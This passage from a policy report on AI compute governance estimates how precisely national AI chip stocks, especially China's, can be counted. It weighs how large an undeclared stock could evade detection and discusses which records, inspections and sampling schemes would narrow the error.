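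Suppose the estimate is 2 million H100e with a σ of 100,000, so the 90% interval runs from 1.836 to 2.164 million. A country could declare the low end without setting off an alarm but might actually hold the high end, which would leave about 330,000 H100e undeclared.

### Three accounts and two thresholds

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁷ takes 320,000. The table compares these two thresholds with the width of the 90% interval for the world's stock, for China's stock, and for a hypothetical account of China's stock with a σ of 1 percent.

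| Account | σ | Smallest hidden stock reliably found | Compared with 32,000 | Compared with 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 20 million H100e | 7% | 4.6 million | 140 times too large | 14 times too large |
| China, independent errors | 22% | 1.35 million | 42 times too large | 4.2 times too large |
| China, correlated errors | 29% | 1.9 million | 59 times too large | 5.9 times too large |
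| China, idealised | 1% | 66,000 | 2.1 times too large | Small enough by a factor of 4.9 |

The σ of 7 percent for the world total is a guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's TPUs, which implies a σ of about 11 percent. Estimates for Nvidia should be more precise, and errors for different companies partly cancel, so 7 percent seems reasonable for the total. If σ were 11 percent for the total, the smallest detectable stock would be 7.2 million H100e.

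The estimate of the world total has a smaller percentage error than the estimate of China's stock, but its error could hide more chips because the total is ten times as large. A test of the world total would also compare it with the sum of every country's declaration, so an alarm wouldn't show which country had cheated.

Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at a much smaller limit for the world, with a rough upper bound of around a million chips in the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest. But their bound treats the 20.2 million as exact, and a σ of 7 percent is 1.4 million chips, which is more than the bound itself. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known, and Epoch AI's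 catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips.

China's account fails both thresholds. If errors are independent, the test would raise an alarm 18 percent of the time if China left 320,000 H100e out of its declaration, and 5.8 percent of the time if it left out 32,000. The second rate is barely above the 5 percent expected for an honest declaration.

Even large gaps that researchers have already noticed would usually go undetected in the national total. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the mix and prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. A declaration that omitted all of them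 would trigger the national test 11 percent of the time. Comparing the two countries' customs records reveals the gap without any estimate of China's stock, though the records alone can't prove that the servers contained smuggled AI chips.

The idealised account would easily reveal 320,000 undeclared chips but would have only a 48 percent chance of revealing 32,000. Reliably detecting 32,000 in a stock of 2 million would require a σ below 0.5 percent. Detecting 320,000 would require a σ of 4.9 percent, less than a quarter of the present figure.

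### A second count of China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a separate estimate of each source of China's chips.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.026 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

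The first three rows, which cover chips physically in China, add up to 1.8 million H100e. If their errors are independent, the total has a 90% interval of very roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. That is about as wide as the 1.55 to 2.9 million interval from this report's account, so the conclusion about hidden chips would be much the same. But the two accounts are far from independent, because ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's sales data.

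ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million, because it includes rented chips. Adding the lower ends of the four ranges, and then the upper ends, gives its published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This method would be right only if all four errors went in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

An agreement that limited the computing power a country can use, wherever the chips are, would have to deal with this wider range. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. These two categories also have the worst data. In ChinaTalk's model, news of the Supermicro case alone raised the median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, an increase of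 more than twice the smaller threshold.

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech referred to 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is just inside the interval of 1.55 to 2.9 million and would pass as a declaration. If it referred to 8-bit operations, the figure equals only 0.8 million H100s and would set off an alarm. The agreement would have to specify the arithmetic precision and the types of chip to include before anyone could test a declaration.

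### When the interval is skewed

The width rule assumes symmetric errors, but the interval for China extends 450,000 H100e below the median and 900,000 above it. Most of this asymmetry comes from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

If the error is log-normal, inspectors should compare ratios instead of differences:

smallest detectable hidden stock = declaration × (upper end ÷ lower end − 1)

The upper end of Epoch AI's typical interval for chip sales is twice the lower end. With an error of that size, a country that declared 1 million H100e would have to hide another 1 million before the test had a 95 percent chance of detecting them.

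For China, treating the interval with independent errors as log-normal gives a ratio of 1.87. If China declared 2 million H100e, it could hide about 1.7 million more before detection became reliable. If it actually held 2 million, it could declare as little as 1.1 million and hide 900,000. The width of the interval, 1.35 million, is between these two hidden amounts, so it remains a useful approximation. None of the three figures is close to meeting either threshold.

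Treating a skewed interval as normal would also set the alarm threshold too low. With a σ of 440,000, the 5th percentile is 1.28 million H100e for a normal distribution and 1.55 million for the skewed one. If inspectors used the normal value, China could leave out another 270,000 H100e without triggering an alarm.

Some evidence suggests that the true figure is in the upper part of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1 kilowatt per H100e, the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use for data centres, this is at least 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's median through 2025 was 660,000, and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would raise it to 1.1 million. The 400,000 gap exceeds the 320,000 threshold, though part of it could reflect different ways of measuring power or faster smuggling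 in 2026.

### What the leftover parts of 2025 could have made

The supply of physical inputs to chips also limits how large an undeclared stock could be, regardless of what any country declares. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 leave about $3.5 billion of HBM and 84,000 CoWoS wafers that the four leading US designers didn't use.

At $15 per gigabyte, the memory comes to

$3.5 billion ÷ $15 = 233 million gigabytes

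The number of chips this could supply depends on the memory in each chip:

limit from memory = 233 million × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

limit from packaging = 84,000 × packages per wafer × packaging yield

At the package areas given earlier, a wafer has room for about 30 H100s or 16 B200s. The table assumes the H200 takes up the same area as the H100, and the B300 the same as the B200. The packaging yield is 97 percent for the two Hopper chips and 80 percent for the two Blackwell chips.

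| Chip | Memory | Limit from memory | Limit from packaging | Lower limit, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 2.8 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 970,000 | 1.1 million | 2.4 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 650,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

A chip needs both memory and packaging, so the lower of the two limits applies. The leftovers of 2025 could have made at most about 2.4 million H100e, which is 75 times the smaller threshold and 7.5 times the larger one. Cheaper memory, at $12 per gigabyte, would hardly change this. There would be a quarter more memory, but packaging would then limit the total to 2.4 million H100e if the chips were H100s, or 2.7 million if they were B200s.

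Packaging capacity is uncertain. Industry reports imply a total of 600,000 to 690,000 wafers for the year, and the four designers used about 561,000. The leftover could be 39,000 to 129,000 wafers, enough for 1.1 to 3.8 million H100s if memory were not a constraint.

The 2.4 million is the most that everyone outside the four tracked designers could have made from these parts. It is a poor estimate of a hidden stock because openly sold chips and idle capacity account for some of the leftovers. Epoch AI also doesn't model the parts that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners keep in inventory, so it probably understates how much memory those two designers used.

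A hidden stock could also be larger than the ceiling. Smuggled Nvidia chips contain memory and packaging that Epoch AI has already attributed to Nvidia, so even a leftover of zero would not show where those chips went. The ceiling also covers only one year and only chips made with new HBM and TSMC's packaging.

The limit on an undeclared stock is tighter when parts are scarce. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used an estimated 97 percent of the HBM. That left about $340 million worth, enough for 270,000 H100s, which would be just below the larger threshold. But Epoch AI warns that its figure for that quarter is sensitive to its assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

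The parts for a smaller programme would be very hard to notice. Making 32,000 H100s takes about $40 million of HBM (0.11 percent of the 2025 supply) and 1,100 packaging wafers (0.17 percent). The σ of the unattributed HBM share is about 6 percentage points, more than 50 times the share the programme would need. Even 320,000 H100s would take only 1.1 percent of the 2025 HBM supply.

### How a government could use the uncertainty

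The calculations so far assume the estimate's errors are random. But a government that wanted to hide chips could choose false figures that fall within the uncertainties inspectors already accept.

A factory could understate its yield and keep the extra dies. In Epoch AI's model of the B200, die yield has a median of 57 percent and a 95th percentile of 66 percent, so a factory that achieved 66 percent could report 57 percent and keep 13 percent of its good dies. For a factory making 1 million H100e a year, that is 130,000 H100e a year, four times the smaller threshold.

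A government could also hide chips by falsely reporting that it had retired them. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 319,000 A100s and A800s, or 100,000 H100e, which is three times the smaller threshold. The government could claim that it had scrapped them all, which would be plausible for chips that are several years old. Baker lists a similar trick, in which a state reports that a disposal site has melted down chips that the state actually kept.

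Baker also describes ways to keep chips out of the records altogether. A declared factory could contain undeclared chip-making machines, and a declared data centre could hold surplus chips, either in a secret room or openly among the declared ones.

Several small lies are harder to notice than one large one. Suppose a country that holds 2 million H100e makes another million in a year and imports 700,000. It reports a yield of 57 percent instead of 60, overstates retirements by 2 percent of its opening stock and leaves out 5 percent of its imports:

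50,000 + 40,000 + 35,000 = 125,000 H100e

Each of these is within the normal uncertainty for its line item. Together they would hide enough chips for almost four simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, but they amount to only 0.3σ in the estimate of China's stock.

Publishing the estimate before the declaration would make cheating even easier. A government that knows its true stock is 2.5 million and reads that inspectors estimate 2.0 million can declare 2.0 million. The figures would match, so there would be no alarm however small σ was. The 95 percent detection probability applies only if the government has to declare before it sees the estimate.

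If errors are normally distributed with a σ of 440,000 H100e, half of all estimates would be below the true stock, by an average of 350,000 H100e. When the inspectors' estimate is too low, a government could hide the difference by declaring the same number. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk already publish estimates for China, so China could adjust a declaration made now to fit them.

### One large diversion or many small ones

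Suppose a country acquires 250,000 H100e every quarter, and inspectors estimate each quarter's total with a standard deviation of 20 percent, or 50,000. The government wants to hide 160,000 over two years. It can hide them all in one quarter, or hide 20,000 in each of the eight quarters, which is 8 percent of that quarter's supply.

The table compares two tests. One checks every quarter separately, and the other checks the running total once, after two years. Both have alarm thresholds that give an honest country a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole two years.

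| Test | Errors between quarters | All 160,000 in one quarter | 20,000 in every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quarters | Independent | 77% | 14% |
| Separate quarters | Correlation of 0.5 | 80% | 12% |
| Running total | Independent | 30% | 30% |
| Running total | Correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 13% |

Checking each quarter separately works fairly well against a sudden diversion, because 160,000 chips are 3.2 standard deviations of a single quarter's error. The running total doesn't distinguish a sudden diversion from a gradual one, because it measures only how many chips are missing at the end. Compared with quarterly checks, it doubles the chance of catching the gradual diversion if errors are independent, but this advantage disappears when half of the variance comes from a shared error.

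Waiting longer would not help much, because the shared part of the error, which has a σ of 14 percent, would remain. A steady 8 percent shortfall is only 0.6 times that σ, so the chance of detecting it would never rise much above 14 percent. Detection would be reliable only if the government held back almost half of its supply.

Hiding chips gradually delays the government, but not by much. After two quarters it would already have 40,000 H100e, more than it needs for the smaller training run. Even if the errors were independent, the separate quarterly tests would have had less than a 4 percent chance of detecting the hiding by then.

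### How growth affects the test

When a national chip stock grows quickly, a fixed number of undeclared chips becomes a shrinking share of the total. If the estimate's percentage error stays the same, the number of undeclared chips that could fit within that error grows as fast as the stock.

The next table starts with China's 2 million H100e and uses the middle forecast of 3.6 million for the end of 2026. It assumes the same growth rate for another year and keeps σ at 22 percent.

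| End of year | Stock | Smallest hidden stock reliably found (3.29σ) | 100,000 hidden H100e as a share of the stock | σ needed to find 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | 3.6 million | 2.6 million | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2027 | 6.5 million | 4.7 million | 1.5% | 1.5% |

To find the same 320,000 chips at the end of 2027, inspectors would need an estimate more than three times as precise as in 2025. If they counted all new chips exactly from the start of 2026, the percentage error would fall as the stock grew, but the uncertainty about the older chips could still hide 1.4 million H100e.

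Growth in the largest data centres reduces the strategic value of an old hidden stock. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. A secret site with 100,000 H100e would have matched the largest known site in September 2024 but had only a third of the largest site's capacity nine months later. This decline matters if governments mainly care about keeping up with rivals. But the same chips would be just as dangerous to an agreement that bans training runs above a fixed size, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous.

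A government that keeps hiding the same share of new chips can also hide more of them as supply grows. If the supply in the two-year example grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for worldwide sales, holding back 8 percent would hide 20,000 H100e in the first quarter and about 99,000 in the eighth. The total would reach 408,000, compared with 160,000 if supply stayed constant. With correlated errors, a check on the running total would still have only a 13 percent chance of detecting the hidden stock, because the hidden share would be the same.

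## Which records and inspections would narrow the error bars

Companies and governments already hold records that could replace many of the estimates in a chip account with counts. The most useful records are those that would remove the most uncertainty. For China, smuggled chips account for 89 percent of the variance in the estimate, so perfect data on everything else would leave it almost as uncertain as it is now.

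The table starts with the account of China's stock in which the errors are independent. It then replaces one line after another with an exact count, beginning with the largest source of error. The last column is 3.29σ.

| Lines counted exactly | σ (H100e) | Smallest hidden stock reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440,000 | 1.4 million |
| Smuggled chips | 148,000 | 490,000 |
| Also Huawei's chips | 89,000 | 290,000 |
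| Also the smaller Chinese designers' chips | 53,000 | 175,000 |
| Also legal Nvidia chips | 18,000 | 59,000 |
| Also AMD chips and retirements | 6,000 | 20,000 |

Exact counts of smuggled chips and Huawei's chips would be enough to detect 320,000 undeclared H100e. To detect 32,000, inspectors would need exact figures for almost every line, including AMD's sales and scrapped chips, which each contribute less than 1 percent of the variance today.

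### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | Part of China's variance it could reduce | Error that would remain | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inventories | Operators | The 89% from smuggling, if matched with Nvidia's sales | Chips in storage, transit or repair | Dummy servers, copied serial numbers |
| Customs records | Governments on both sides of a border | Some of the same 89% | Values in dollars, broad product categories | False descriptions, routes through third countries |
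| Chinese designers' shipments by model | Huawei, Cambricon and others | About 10% | Disputed chip ratings, unsold stock | A second set of books |
| Packaging logs | Packaging plants | The same 10% | Chips that fail later | Working chips logged as failures |
| Wafer and test records | SMIC and TSMC | Most of the same 10% | Packaging losses, stored dies | Good dies logged as scrap |
| HBM deliveries by customer | Memory makers | Some of the same 10% | Stored memory, chips without HBM | Front companies |
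| Nvidia's and AMD's shipments by model | Nvidia and AMD | About 1% | Resale after delivery | Front companies |

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, but inspectors could estimate their number by subtraction. Nvidia would supply the serial numbers of the chips it had sold, and data centres outside China would report which ones they held. The smuggled chips would be among those that nobody reported. This would work without China's permission, but only if reporting were nearly complete. Nvidia's disclosed Hopper and Blackwell sales outside China come to about 11.5 million H100e. If 1 percent of that went unreported, the gap would be 115,000 H100e, and some of those chips would be in warehouses or repair shops.

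The US government already has part of this record. Exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and export-control and customs officials can read the filings. But the filings only give a running total of shipments and don't show what a site holds now. Only data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Chips also become harder to trace after the first sale, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world.

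Nvidia's count of its legal sales to China would barely narrow the interval, but it would help show whether the 1.4 million unexplained Nvidia cards in IDC's figures exist.

If inspectors can enter a factory, the best place to count chips is after packaging. In the full-year error budget for the B200, complete foundry records would remove 79 percent of the variance, leaving only the uncertainty about packaging yield, which has a σ of about 8 percent. A log of working packages would also remove that uncertainty, because each working package is a chip.

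The earlier records still help because they make the packaging log harder to falsify. A plant that left 32,000 H100s out of its log would also have to account for 32,000 logic dies and 160,000 memory stacks. The stacks come from a different company, often in another country, with its own delivery records. This check is much weaker for Huawei, since nobody outside the company knows who makes some of its HBM, and its Ascend 950PR doesn't use any. Wasil and colleagues note that a government can also avoid customs records by making chips at home or using older ones.

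### Replacing a price with a count

Audited shipment counts would help most in a country that buys its chips openly. Suppose such a country has acquired 1.7 million H100e through recorded purchases, made 200,000 and received 100,000 through untracked resellers. Analysts estimate the purchases from revenue and price, with a σ of 10 percent. Auditors then replace that estimate with the vendors' shipment counts, which have a σ of 0.5 percent.

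| | Estimate (H100e) | σ before the audit | σ after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 8,500 |
| Domestic production | 200,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Untracked resellers | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total** | **2.0 million** | **182,000** | **65,000** |

The 90% interval narrows from 1.70–2.30 million to 1.89–2.11 million, and the smallest hidden stock that inspectors could reliably find falls from 600,000 to about 210,000. Untracked resellers account for 60 percent of the remaining variance, although they supplied only 5 percent of the chips. Domestic production accounts for most of the rest, so auditing the purchases more carefully would barely narrow the interval further.

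An equally good audit of China's legal Nvidia chips would lower σ only from 440,000 to 437,000.

### What changes when inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors tolerate a small amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) at plants that handle powder or solutions. At facilities that handle sealed, identifiable items such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA (1985) normally expects no difference between the books and the physical inventory.

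A list of serial numbers would let inspectors account for AI chips individually, as they do for nuclear fuel assemblies. A missing serial number can't be put down to measurement error, so the owner would have to explain what happened to that chip.

Owners would often have a good explanation for missing chips, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. In a stock of 2 million, that would be 9,000 chips a year. If inspectors accepted every report of a broken chip without checking, a government could report working chips as broken at that rate and remove 32,000 from its records in less than four years. Owners should therefore have to hand over the broken chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy them and certify their destruction.

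Inspectors also need to check that a chip is real. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering. A stronger but slower test is to switch on the chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

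### How many chips to check

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false item, the sampling formula from Baker's costing becomes

checks = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − false items ÷ declared items) ≈ 3 × declared items ÷ false items

Suppose a country declares 2 million chips, and 32,000 of them are dummies or are missing from their declared locations. Inspectors would need to check 186 chips chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these false entries. They would need about 1,900 checks if there were 3,200 false entries, and about 18,700 if there were 320. The number of checks depends on the share of entries that are false, so inspectors would need no more checks in a country with twice as many chips and twice as many false entries.

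The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they examine. If one fake in five fooled them, they would need 233 checks instead of 186, and if every fake did, no number of checks would be enough.

Travel could cost more than the checks. If the 2 million chips were divided equally among 100 sites, a random sample of 186 would take inspectors to about 85 of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alternative in which officials pick serial numbers at random and owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. This works well against smuggling across borders. It would be much less useful for finding chips that a government had moved to a secret domestic site, because the government could retrieve any requested chip in time.

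An operator might also claim that a requested chip had just left for another site. To counter this, Baker proposes requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

### Chips that are on nobody's list

Sampling can't reveal an undeclared site, because inspectors choose what to check only from the declaration. If a government accurately declared 2 million chips but hid another million in a tunnel, all 186 checks would pass.

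Nuclear safeguards had the same gap. In 1985 the IAEA acknowledged that its agreements contained no specific procedure for checking that a country's first inventory was complete. Its statute also did not allow it to search for secret nuclear activities.

Inspectors could partly account for undeclared chips by drawing their sample from the seller's records. If they picked chips at random from Huawei's shipment list and asked where each one was, any given undeclared chip would be as likely to be picked as any declared one. This works only if the list is complete. A full register would also make any unlisted chip evidence of a violation, wherever inspectors found it.

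### What the proposals recommend

Most proposals for AI agreements include some form of chip accounting. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven call for a register of chip locations, seven for on-site inspectors and six for tracking chip production. Only three call for inspections of chip factories, although a register can't be more complete than the production records it is based on.

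Baker gives the most detailed plan for factories. Instruments on the machines would measure output, and inspectors would monitor purchases of materials and equipment and everything that left the site. There would be further checks at data centres, during transport and at disposal sites, so a violator would have to get past at least five layers of checks. Baker tentatively considers the system highly reliable.

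Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, which foreign inspectors could spot-check. They would then register existing clusters in order of size:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ training ban | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
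| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, inspectors would register each cluster at about the time it could first complete a banned run on its own, or slightly earlier. The schedule is less safe if clusters can work together. Thirty unregistered clusters of 100 H100s could complete a banned run in about four days if they lost no efficiency by working together.

Researchers broadly agree on which methods are ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-site inspection, analysis of trade data and monitoring of chip factories as deployable now. A chip register would take some engineering but no fundamental research. Meters built into the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Scher and Thiergart also think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but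 that most of the other methods they studied need years of research.

The sources agree less about sales records. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification, even for clusters as small as 16 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness, because buyers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. Scher and colleagues assume a treaty that opens the manufacturers' own files, while Avellar and Grunewald consider what US officials could do within about a year under existing law. An agreement should therefore require sales records from manufacturers as well as buyers.

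Chips could also report their own locations. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and rate the method highly effective. But it works only for chips that are installed and connected, and a government could keep its hidden chips offline.

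### Would good accounts be enough?

The case for relying on accounts is that few companies supply advanced logic, packaging and memory, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre is technically sufficient today. Governments could halt production at any factory that refused to be tracked. A government that wanted to cheat would need suppliers in several countries to falsify matching records.

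Tracking also works against small, dispersed sites, because it follows the chips before anyone can hide them. Spreading a training run over many sites is inefficient, so a violator would need more chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a register covering most chips would be hard to evade in this way. The register would also become more complete over time. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, uncounted older chips would make up 15 percent of the total after two years of exact counting.

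Those older chips are the main problem for this view. Their share would shrink, but most would still work. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, a hidden stock of 100,000 would lose only 450 chips each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that a violator could also add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and secretly push a training run over the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for existing hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

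Records from TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would also miss much of the computing power that China's own supply chain produces. Epoch AI forecasts that 57 percent of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 will come from chips without foreign HBM, and SMIC can make the dies for those chips.

Nuclear history also suggests that material accounts rarely expose secret sites. Baker reviewed the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that the agency's ordinary procedures were not the main trigger in any of them. In three, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began. In the fourth, Iraq, the IAEA had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

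Intelligence gathering has limits too. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Insiders might reveal a small site, since large AI projects involve many people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4). But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and spying as unclear, and warns that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a project.

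For China's existing stock, the case for intelligence and inspections is stronger than the case for accounting, because smuggling is the largest source of error and no supplier's records show where the smuggled chips went. Accounting has the stronger case for chips that TSMC has yet to make, provided that inspectors can see the records.

Governments could test both views before they sign anything, for example by matching suppliers' past sales against data-centre inventories to see how many chips remain unexplained. If 1 percent of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 were unexplained, those 200,000 H100e would be too few for a hidden stock of 320,000 but more than enough for one of 32,000. Ruling out the smaller stock would require reducing the unexplained share to below 0.16 percent.

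A blind trial would test the methods more directly. One team would remove a known number of chips from a country's records, and a second team would try to find the gap, first from accounts alone and then with inspections and intelligence. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar exercises, in which a team plays the cheating government. If the second team could find 32,000 missing chips from the accounts alone, the case for relying on accounts would be much stronger.

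Delaying the count would make the accounting harder, because every chip made before it starts adds to the stock that inspectors have to find by other means. On the growth path used earlier, starting at the end of 2027 instead of 2026 would nearly double China's uncounted stock.
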